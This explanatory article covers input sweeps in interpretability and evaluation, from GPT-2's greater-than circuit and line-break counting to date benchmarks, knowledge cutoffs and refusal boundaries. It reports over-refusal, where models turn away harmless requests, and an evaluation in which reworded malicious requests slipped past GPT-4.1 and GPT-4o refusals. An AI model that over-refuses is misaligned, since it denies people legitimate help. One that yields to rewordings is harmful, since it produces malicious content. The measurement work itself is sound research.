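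Hanna and colleagues also swept the length of a list of random years. After a short list, GPT-2 mostly continued with a year later than the last one. The share of earlier years rose smoothly with list length and reached half when the list contained 20 years. The greater-than circuit was active here too, although a random list gives no reason to predict a later year. In a later replication, Goodfire re-examined the original task using transcoder features.

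### Counting characters in a line

Line breaking involves a similar comparison, but the prompt doesn't state the numbers being compared. Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of limited width. To predict where a line in such a text will break, a model must count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. It must also learn the length of each token, because tokens don't come labelled with their lengths.

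In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width and predicted most breaks correctly by the third line.

In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the likely next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. The word takes ten characters with the space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should break the line. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

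Ten features represent the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap and grow wider at higher counts. Two or three features are active at a time, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. The team had trouble interpreting such features from the texts that activated them most, and understood their roles only when it measured them on the wrapped texts.

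The features are pieces of a simpler structure. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. If the counts lay along a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line were extremely long, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing so much length or so many dimensions.

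Haiku uses the curve in several steps.

1. Attention heads in the first two layers build up the count from the lengths of the tokens. Each head contributes a rough estimate, and their sum is more accurate.
2. The line breaks earlier in the text carry a similar curve for the line width.
3. Other attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare the two. A head's weights rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.
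4. Later features combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. Some favour a line break if the word is too long, and others suppress it if the word just fits.

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain in the line, because it responds similarly with 5 and with 17 remaining. Two other heads respond most strongly at other distances, and the sum of all three responses distinguishes distances across the whole range.

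The team also swept the count inside the model, without changing the text. They ran the example with 42 characters and replaced the part of the internal vector that represents the count:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here a is the original vector, $\mu_{42}$ is the average vector for a count of 42, and $\mu_c$ is the average for a count of c. The team made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, for a range of values of c. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The expected boundary is at 40, where ten characters remain and the next word just fits.

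This is stronger evidence than Hanna and colleagues had for how GPT-2 represents years. They too found an ordered curve, but removing the dimensions that formed it had little effect. When they erased all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the attention heads, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. In Haiku, erasing the count dimensions caused large errors only where the text should break.

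The study tested every character count up to 150, but only line widths that were multiples of five. It therefore skipped 72, a common width in plain-text emails. Nothing suggests that Haiku fails at that width, but the results don't rule it out.

The limit the team did find lies outside the grid, as in GPT-2. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the prediction of a line break, although the line lengths stayed the same. In logs of code changes, "@@" marks a place where the count may need to restart, and some of the counting heads attended to it here as well. Of the 180 character pairs the team tried, most had a moderate effect, while a few, mainly ones used in code, disrupted the prediction substantially.

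### How gradual components add up to a cutoff

In both models, the components respond gradually over wide ranges, yet the output changes within a few steps. A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Take a smooth wave that depends only on the gap between the end year y and the start year x:

$$\sin(\omega(y-x)) = \cos(\omega x)\sin(\omega y) - \sin(\omega x)\cos(\omega y)$$

Each term on the right is a function of the start year times a function of the end year, which is the form that a neuron's contribution takes. Two such components therefore produce a wave that moves with the start year, which neither can do alone. Adding K waves of increasing frequency gives

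$$S_K(y-x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2k-1}\sin\left(\frac{(2k-1)\pi(y-x)}{100}\right)$$

As K grows, this sum approaches +1 for years after the start year and −1 for years before it. The table shows how much of the rise from −1 to +1 happens between the year before the start year and the year after it.

| Waves | Components | Share of the rise within those two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4% |
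| 5 | 10 | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 39% |
| 25 | 50 | 87% |

None of these components has a jump anywhere. The fast waves change quickly near the start year, and elsewhere the waves largely cancel.

Softmax then makes the change in probability sharper. If the valid years have logits 3 higher than the invalid ones, each valid year gets about 20 times as much probability as each invalid year, because e³ is about 20.

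GPT-2's neurons are less regular than these waves, but the calculation is fairly close to what happens in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves of this kind described the count curve almost as well as the best possible set of components, explaining at most 10% less of the variation. A sum of a limited number of waves has ripples on either side of the jump, and they found the same pattern, as expected, in the similarity between Haiku's representations of different counts.

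When a sweep shows a cutoff in the model's output, that cutoff need not appear in any single component. A neuron or feature can matter a great deal at the cutoff even if its activation changes only slightly there. Removing it may blur or shift the cutoff instead of eliminating it.

### Leap years and other calendar rules

Calendars suit sweeps because their rules are exact. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year that is not divisible by 400. The pattern repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, and the date solver in *DateSAT* (2026) uses this cycle in its calculations. A model could follow a simpler rule and still be right about almost every year.

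| Rule the model might follow | 1900 | 2000 | 2100 | Wrong answers, 1801–2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Divisible by 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Divisible by 4, but never a century year | No | No | No | 1 |

The rule "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4" is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests with present-day dates can't distinguish it from the full rule. Between 1801 and 2200 it is wrong only for 1900, 2100 and 2200, and a random sample of 50 years from that range would miss all three about two times in three. Testing every year in the range takes 400 prompts. A good prompt would be "What date comes after 28 February 2100?", because a model may have memorised which century years are leap years without using that knowledge in calculations.

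Nobody appears to have published such a sweep for a current model. Existing tests include scattered leap-year questions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), for instance, asks for the number of days between 25 February and 10 March 2024. It puts leap-year questions in the same difficulty level as questions that cross the end of a month or year, so the score for that level doesn't show whether the model failed on leap years.

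Researchers have studied clock changes more closely. When daylight saving time begins in much of the United States, clocks skip from 1:59 am to 3:00 am. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests models on this skipped hour, the repeated hour in autumn, the international date line and week numbering, mostly with dates from 2024 to 2026. On 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Both are small models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

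The study also trained open models on 60,011 computer-generated questions. The models did well on new questions from the same generator but much worse on the realistic ones.

| Trained model | Generated questions | Realistic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 39.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 45.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74.6% | 36.6% |

The models may have learned the generator's wording instead of the calendar, but other differences account for part, though not all, of the drop. Twenty-five realistic questions about week numbering require a date as the answer, whereas the generated ones require a week label. Mistral also has no recorded answer for 68 of the 500 realistic questions, and those count as wrong.

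The generated questions about the skipped hour add 30, 60 or 90 minutes to a starting time. These steps are too coarse to show whether a model skips the hour at exactly the right moment, but a sweep in one-minute steps would show this.

### Distant dates

Models also tend to do worse on dates far from the present. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) tested models on date calculations such as "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" GPT-4o-mini got 57% right, and the best of the open models, OLMo-2-7B, got 65%. Accuracy was up to ten percentage points lower on uncommon historical and future dates, whose digits tokenisers tend to split in less natural ways.

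Rare dates also appear less often in training text, so token splitting may not be the cause of errors on them. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that more splitting went with lower accuracy in Hausa and Arabic, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.89, but the correlation in English was only −0.17. Tokenisation is therefore a weak explanation for errors on English dates, although a sweep should still control for it.

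Bhatia and colleagues grouped dates into four periods, with divisions at 2000, 2010 and the end of 2025. An average for each period can't show whether accuracy declines steadily or drops at a particular year. Recording the size of each error, and not just whether the answer was right, would also help identify the cause. The 10,000-day period in their example includes seven leap days, so a model that ignored leap days would give a date exactly a week too early.

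*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) is better suited to a sweep because its question templates accept any date. The questions require converting dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others, including the Hebrew, Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars. On dates from 1960 to 2060, six models averaged 34.5% accuracy and did worse on future dates. A system that wrote and ran code reached 95.3%. A boundary in a model's unaided answers may therefore disappear when the model can use a date library.

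### Shifting the year in a question

Real events set the cutoffs for some questions about years. The right answer to "Who was the prime minister of Pakistan in 1992?" changes with the year only when someone else takes office. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, report that a Mistral-7B model answered "Nawaz Sharif" for 1992 and also for 1970, 1995 and 2010. A sweep over every year would show whether the model ever changes its answer, and whether it does so in the right year.

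They tested the effect of the year more broadly by moving it by 1, 5 or 10 years in 3,000 questions and measuring how often six models still gave the answer to the original question. GPT-4 did so 43.1% of the time with the original year, 13.3% after a shift of one year, 17.0% after five and 13.3% after ten. The other models had the same pattern. The original answer may be wrong for the new year, so a lower score is not necessarily a failure.

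Wallat and colleagues suggest that repeating events, such as elections, cause the higher score at five years. This is doubtful, because many elections follow a four-year cycle and the test didn't include a shift of four. The scores for one and ten years are also almost identical in all six models, which is surprising for such different shifts. Testing every shift from −12 to +12 years would show whether the scores follow a cycle and how long it is.

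In another of their tests, GPT-4 had to say which of two historical events came first. Its accuracy rose from 54% for events in the same year to 64% for events five years apart, 79% for thirty years and 87% for a century. This boundary is far more gradual than the one in GPT-2's year predictions. The prompt gives GPT-2 the start year, whereas GPT-4 must recall both dates, and it gave the right year for only 77% of events.

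### Stated and measured knowledge cutoffs

A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. The model's responses may change gradually around that date. Developers usually publish it, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that they do so to warn users about outdated answers, and that a model may contain information about events up to a few months later.

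Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built the densest test of dates, *LLMLagBench*. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. The same language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and they used an algorithm to look for dates at which the average score changed. The questions are close enough together in time to locate a change, although this is not quite an input sweep because each date has different questions.

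| Model | Developer's stated date | Date the model gave | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

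Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. The developer's stated date is more reliable but can still be off by many months. For GPT-OSS-120B, scores fell ten months before OpenAI's stated date.

After the last change, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions and GPT-OSS-120B only 32%, so GPT-OSS-120B gave many more wrong answers. A model may also decline a question it could answer correctly, because its developer trained it to decline questions about anything after a certain date. Pęzik and colleagues tracked refusals separately for this reason.

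Many models had two changes, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these reflect separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine developers had a change in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder then, or the web text that all the developers use may have changed. Grok-4 kept scoring well until late 2024, so the questions could still be answered. Replacing the questions from those weeks with new ones about the same period would help to distinguish between these explanations.

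With open models, researchers can measure how well a model predicts different versions of a text instead of asking it questions. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses an existing method that compares Wikipedia text month by month and takes the month the model predicts best as the model's effective cutoff. The study also tested OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, with three phrasings of each question. Some answers were current as of 2023 and others were years out of date, so a single cutoff date can't describe all of a model's knowledge.

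### Telling a model what date it is

Users can also prompt a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests this with facts that have changed, such as who is president of the United States.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) told models to assume that the current date was a week, a month or a year before an unpredictable event, and then asked for the event's exact date. A correct answer shows that the model used knowledge it should have ignored. The table gives the rates of correct answers when models received no further instructions, counting only events whose dates they knew.

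| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 35% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 97% | 86% |

An explicit instruction not to use later information lowered GPT-4o's rates to 38%, 10% and 4%, but barely lowered Gemini's. Models seem less able to ignore an event that is close to the pretended date. Lucky guesses may explain a small part of this, because a guess of some day in the coming week is more likely to be right when the event is only a week away. Three distances are too few to show where the rate starts to rise, and all three models date from 2024.

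*ViAdminShift* (2026) tests 16 models, some of them much newer, on places in Vietnam before and after an administrative reform in 2025. For units that the reform had merged into others, twelve models gave only the old answer in 89% to 100% of cases when the prompt had no date, so a date before the reform could hardly change their answers. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also responded to a date after the reform, which lowered their share of purely old answers from between 6% and 70% to between 0% and 38%.

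These results show that the stated date affects the answers, but not at which date the answers change. Finding that date would require running the same question with every date in the months around the reform. If an answer changes on the day of the reform, the model has probably learned when it took effect. A change at the start of 2026 would suggest a cruder rule based on the year. The same kind of sweep could help find unwanted behaviour that only certain dates trigger.

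## Where refusals begin and end

A model that refuses a request once may answer the same request another time. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated several chains of reasoning from the same prompt and found that, for some prompts, some chains led to a refusal and others to an answer. A refusal sweep therefore needs to record the probability that the model refuses each prompt.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, write this probability as $B_\theta(x)$, where x is the input and θ stands for the model's weights. They compare it with the behaviour the developer wants:

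$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in } H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model should refuse some requests and answer the rest, so the correct refusal rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between them. The model's actual refusal rate tends to change more gradually and may change in the wrong place. If the rate is high for a request the model should answer, the model over-refuses and turns away people with legitimate questions. It helps with something harmful when the rate is low for a request it should refuse.

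### Harm has no agreed scale

Unlike birth dates, harmful requests have no fixed order or equal steps between them. People disagree about whether a fake prescription is worse than a phishing email, and nobody can say how much worse one is than the other. Intent and context make ranking them harder, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about an overdose.

Researchers often use a few discrete levels instead. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorted 300 requests into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"). This jump may not reflect a sharp cutoff, because each level contains different requests and the labels are Gondil's own. With two more levels between 3 and 4, the refusal rate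 might rise more gradually.

Gondil also concludes that models are rarely undecided, because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design makes such rates almost impossible, since most requests had three wordings with one response each, so the rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A more informative measure is the number of requests with mixed results, which was 75 out of 300 for GPT-5.2 and between 32 and 38 for the two Claude models.

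Some sets of requests graded by severity show no boundary between compliance and refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the open model OLMo-3 received requests with harmful intent at four levels of severity. Its refusal rates at those levels were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%.

A ladder is easier to interpret when the researcher controls the defect in the prompt. *RefusalBench* (2025) alters questions and their source texts so that the model should decline to answer, with alterations of low, medium or high degree. Refusals increased at each step in every model, and the average rise was largest between low and medium, at 47 percentage points. But these refusals depend on whether the source supports an answer, not on whether the answer would do harm.

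Three other designs avoid the need for a scale of harm.

| Design | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric sweep | An age, dose or quantity in a fixed template | The value at which refusals begin or end |
| Matched requests | The harmful element, with the topic or task held constant | Whether the model distinguishes similar requests |
| Neighbourhood of rewordings | The wording of one request | How stable a refusal is |

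### Ages, doses and quantities

A numeric sweep for refusals would vary an age, dose or quantity in small steps and record where refusals begin. This is the closest equivalent to the sweeps of sums and years, but no published study appears to have done it, so there are no measured cutoffs to compare.

A sweep across user ages would have to control for the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. *MinorBench* (2025) tests models on 299 prompts about content that is risky for children, using four different system prompts. GPT-4o-mini refused between 4.3% and 97.0% of the 299 prompts, depending on the system prompt. An age cutoff could therefore differ from one operator's product to another's.

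*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) examines an age limit of 13. Models judged children's ages from recordings or transcripts, both by estimating the age and by answering yes or no when asked if the child was over 13. In every comparison on recordings, the estimates placed children at 13 or older less often than the yes-or-no answers did. On transcripts, the age estimates of one model, Nemotron, were far too high, but its yes-or-no answers stopped most children from passing as adults. A sweep could therefore find different boundaries for the same model and age limit, depending on how the question is asked.

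The answer format can also affect whether a model refuses. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models tended to refuse harmless tasks more often when the prompt did not require an answer. With such prompts, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time on a task about offensiveness. A template that ends with "Answer Yes or No" might therefore hide refusals that ordinary users would see. For a refusal sweep, it is better to let the model reply freely and then grade the replies.

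### Matched requests

A matched test compares requests that differ only in the element that makes one of them harmful. The most detailed recent example is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task, such as designing a molecule that binds to a protein, but have different targets. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls.

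The refusal rates for the three versions averaged 20.0%, 33.6% and 41.8% over 18 models, but few individual models showed this gradual rise.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
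| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.5 refused borderline requests less often than benign ones, so methods that rely on refusals rising steadily with harmfulness, such as bisection, would be unreliable. The boundary also moved between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Refusals of benign requests more than doubled, although 4.6 already refused every dual-use request.

Refusals depended on the task as well as the target. The four Anthropic models refused every borderline request in seven of the eight task types, but only 35% of those that asked for data-analysis scripts. Almost all of their refusals cited safety policy, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them to Anthropic's whole service, which may include separate filters, and not necessarily to the models' weights. Refusals found by a sweep through a commercial service likewise can't necessarily be attributed to the model's weights.

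A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises harm or that it refuses almost everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, separates these possibilities. Let h be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and f the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(h) + z(f)\right]$$

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse requests of both kinds. The table shows what happens to an invented model if d′ stays at 2 and only c changes.

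| c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| −2 | 99.9% | 84% | 16 |

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt. Response bias (c) averaged 0.55 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.30 with prompts that encouraged refusing, and the difference was in the same direction in every model. Differences in discriminability (d′) were smaller and less consistent, with averages of 2.46 for the answering prompts and 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence.

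For a model with a d′ of 2.35, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested their three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence for the newest systems is weaker. They also count clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, which lowers d′ for a model that responds to harmful requests in those ways.

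Even an irrelevant addition to the prompt can shift a model's refusal threshold. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this threshold with c and found that a blank image shifts it.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues tried to train the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. In one version, they trained it only on requests that it should refuse. Its refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set, up from 2%. These prompts can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

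Researchers created pairs of requests on the same topic, one with harmful intent and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data of a similar version of the model made it much better at telling the two kinds apart in new pairs.

| Result on new pairs | Without the harmless requests | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
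| d′ | 1.84 | 2.89 |
| c | −0.48 | 0.29 |

The test had 1,539 harmless requests and 1,539 harmful ones. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. Calculations from the refusal rates show that it became less willing to refuse (measured by c) but also better at telling the two kinds of request apart (measured by d′). If only c had changed, reducing refusals of harmless requests to 4.16% would have reduced refusals of harmful ones to about 54%.

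This is good evidence that matched training examples can sharpen a refusal boundary. But it covers only one topic and mainly one model, and the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, though from different source prompts.

### Rewording one request

Matched pairs test whether a model notices a change in what the user wants, while a set of close rewordings tests whether it responds the same way when the request is phrased differently. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with requests for malicious content that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, wrote 25 variants of each, sent each variant once and classified the responses by hand.

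| Result | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompts | 66 | 65 |
| Variants refused | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Base prompts with at least one variant not refused | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Expected share if every variant had the same chance of failing | 74% | 67% |

The average refusal rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of about 95% could mean that the model fails to refuse a few variants of every base prompt, or that it fails on every variant of 3 of the 66 base prompts and on none of the others. These two cases would need different repairs.

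Heverin's results lie between these extremes. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 87 variants, all of which came from 21 base prompts, or about four variants each. If every variant had an independent 5.3% chance of failing, all 25 variants of a base prompt would produce refusals with probability

$$(1 - 0.053)^{25} \approx 0.26$$

This would leave 74% of base prompts with at least one failure, more than twice the actual share. Most refusals therefore held across all 25 wordings.

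To measure this stability, Heverin used the entropy of the responses to the variants of each base prompt:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of responses in category $k$ (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). The entropy is zero if all the responses fall in the same category, and the median entropy was zero for both models. The type of content mattered more than the style of rewording. Neither model complied with any variant of a request for malware code, but GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of the variants that asked for ransomware text, and GPT-4o failed to refuse 16%.

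These rates may overstate the danger. Some variants were requests for less than the original, such as a general description, so answering them may sometimes have been appropriate. Heverin also sent each variant only once, so a single failure could be due to random sampling rather than the wording. The rates could also be too low, because the test excludes harmful requests that the models answered in their original form.

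The share of base prompts with at least one failure also depends on how many variants a researcher writes, and would probably be higher with 100 variants than with 25. The share is therefore a poor score for comparing models across studies, though it is still a useful warning that averages can hide failures.

### Harmless requests close to harmful ones

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked for a refusal boundary in the model's internal vectors. They recorded the final vector at the last token of each prompt and projected these vectors onto two dimensions. Harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse often lay near the border between them.

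Pan and colleagues used this pattern to find more such prompts:

1. They generated harmful requests and had a language model rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound sensitive.
2. They collected rewritten prompts that several models refused.
3. They calculated the average direction v from the harmful prompts to these refused harmless ones.
4. They scored each remaining rewrite by how closely its own shift from the harmful original matched that direction.

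The score is a cosine similarity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{harmful}}) \cdot v}{\lVert g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{harmful}} \rVert}$$

where each g is a prompt's vector after the projection and v has length 1. The prompts with the highest scores made up the new test set.

| Model | Refusals in the original pool | Refusals in the selected set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
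| Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The method clearly finds prompts that Llama 2 over-refuses, but it had much less effect on the DeepSeek models. The results are also better evidence of how to find refusals than of where the boundary lies. The search began with harmless prompts that models had refused, so we would expect similar prompts to produce more refusals even if they were not at a boundary. Pan and colleagues also assume that a straight line can separate safe from unsafe prompts, but they acknowledge that this may not always be true.

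A more direct test would be to mix the vectors of a harmless and a harmful request in small steps, as in the experiments on activation plateaus, and record where the response changes.

Training on the selected prompts reduced over-refusal only slightly. It lowered a Llama 2 model's refusal rate on the new test set from 32.6% to 31.8%, while training on randomly chosen prompts lowered it to 32.3%.

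### Sweeps of steering strength

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and push the model towards refusal from the inside. This method, called activation steering, adds a multiple of a direction r to the model's internal vector x:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

The swept parameter here is the steering strength α, which isn't a quantity in the prompt. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated r by subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for prompts the model should decline. They did this for 11 kinds of prompt, including requests for hate speech, questions with missing information and harmless questions that models over-refuse.

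Joad and colleagues then tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. As they increased the steering strength α in Gemma 2 9B, refusals of both groups rose. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed at high ones. At α = 100, the model refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. The directions differed more in the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited safety or said that it lacked information.

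In the table for the invented model, the gap closes as c falls from 0 to −2. Strong steering mostly makes the model more likely to refuse, without making it better at judging when it should. There is no gap at α = 0 because Joad and colleagues balanced the prompts.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found a similarly steady response in eight models. A full push along a model's own refusal direction always changed its refusal rate more than a push half that size. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed the rate by at most two percentage points, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the model.

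To find the age or dose at which a model starts to refuse, a researcher has to vary the age or dose in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. A steering curve instead shows the value of α at which the model starts to refuse harmless prompts, which a user can't reach by typing a different age or dose.

A researcher could still combine sweeps with steering by varying the user's age and measuring how much steering it takes to make the model refuse at each age. If the amount shrinks steadily from age 30 down to 18, the model probably treats youth as a matter of degree. If it stays constant and then drops to zero between 18 and 17, the model has probably learned a sharp age limit.

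### When a sharp cutoff is correct

Some rules have sharp limits, and a model that applies them should have a cutoff. Suppose a model recommends a beer to users who are 18 or older and refuses younger ones. This matches the legal age for buying alcohol in England, but the model might have learned the law or might apply the same age everywhere. To distinguish these rules, we can vary both the age and the country in a prompt such as "I'm [age] and live in [country]. Which beer should I buy for a barbecue?"

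| Rule the invented model might follow | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local legal age for buying beer | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| 18 everywhere | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The American age everywhere | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Testing every age from 10 to 30 in all three countries takes 63 prompts, each run several times. A cutoff that moves with the law is good evidence that the model has learned a legal limit. A gradual boundary would be a fault here, because a model that refused half of American users aged 20 to 22 would be too lenient with those under the legal age and too strict with the rest.

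The maximum daily dose on a medicine's label is an exact number, but the danger of a given dose depends on the person's weight, health and other medicines. A model's advice should change when a user asks about a dose above the limit, but refusing could deny urgent information to someone who has already taken too much. A sweep over doses should therefore record what the model advises as well as whether it refuses.

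Many other requests have no outside limit to compare with the cutoff. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice that depends on where the model is used rather than an objective fact. A civics tutor and a campaign tool might need different boundaries, so a sweep can show where each one refuses but not whether that boundary is right.

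The protein-design benchmark is an intermediate case. Its risk levels follow official classifications of pathogens and toxins, so a jump in refusals between levels could mean that a model has learned those classifications or that it reacts to the names of dangerous organisms. Comparing refusals for harmless proteins and toxins from the same listed organism could help show which. If a model refuses both equally often, it is probably reacting to the organism's name. Even the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not automatically correct.

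## What explanations from examples miss and what sweeps miss

Goodfire's replication of the greater-than study describes the same features of GPT-2 Small from individual examples and from a sweep, so the two methods can be compared directly. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text and then took four steps.

1. They built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".
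2. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they kept the 16 features with the strongest effect on it.
3. They ran the same sentence with about 100 start years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every two-digit ending.
4. They collected each feature's top-activating examples and compared them with the sweep.

| Feature | Where its top examples occur | What the sweep found |
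|---|---|---|
| 461858 | Before larger numbers in a sequence | Active only for start years 6 to 14; favours endings from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Before numbers under 30 in dates, timestamps and forum posts | Active only for start year 11; favours endings around 11 |
| 402486 | Before numbers under 31 in citations and legal documents | Active only for start years under 27; favours small endings |
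| 425104 | Before the larger years in passages full of dates | Favours endings above 60, whatever the start year |

In the sweep, feature 461858 is active for only nine start years, and Goodfire suspects that many similar features cover other ranges. The feature's top examples don't reveal this limit on the start year. Their numbers lie between about 10 and 30, which suggests a range, but someone who read only these examples might still take the feature for a general detector of rising numbers. The graph includes the feature because it is active for 1711, but doesn't show that it would be inactive for 1715.

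Feature 425104 has the opposite mismatch. Its top examples suggest that it responds to the order of the dates in the text, but in the sweep the start year makes little difference. The feature raises the ending 62 even when the start year is 90.

The team says the cause of these mismatches is unclear. They suggest that scoring each feature separately ignores how features interact, and that a score designed for neurons may not work well for transcoder features, which write to several layers.

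Part of the mismatch for feature 425104 follows from the score. As with the neurons in the original study, the start year can only scale a feature's fixed effect on each ending. So no single feature can show a greater-than rule in this sweep, whatever its top examples suggest. Top examples show when a feature is active, but not how it affects the output.

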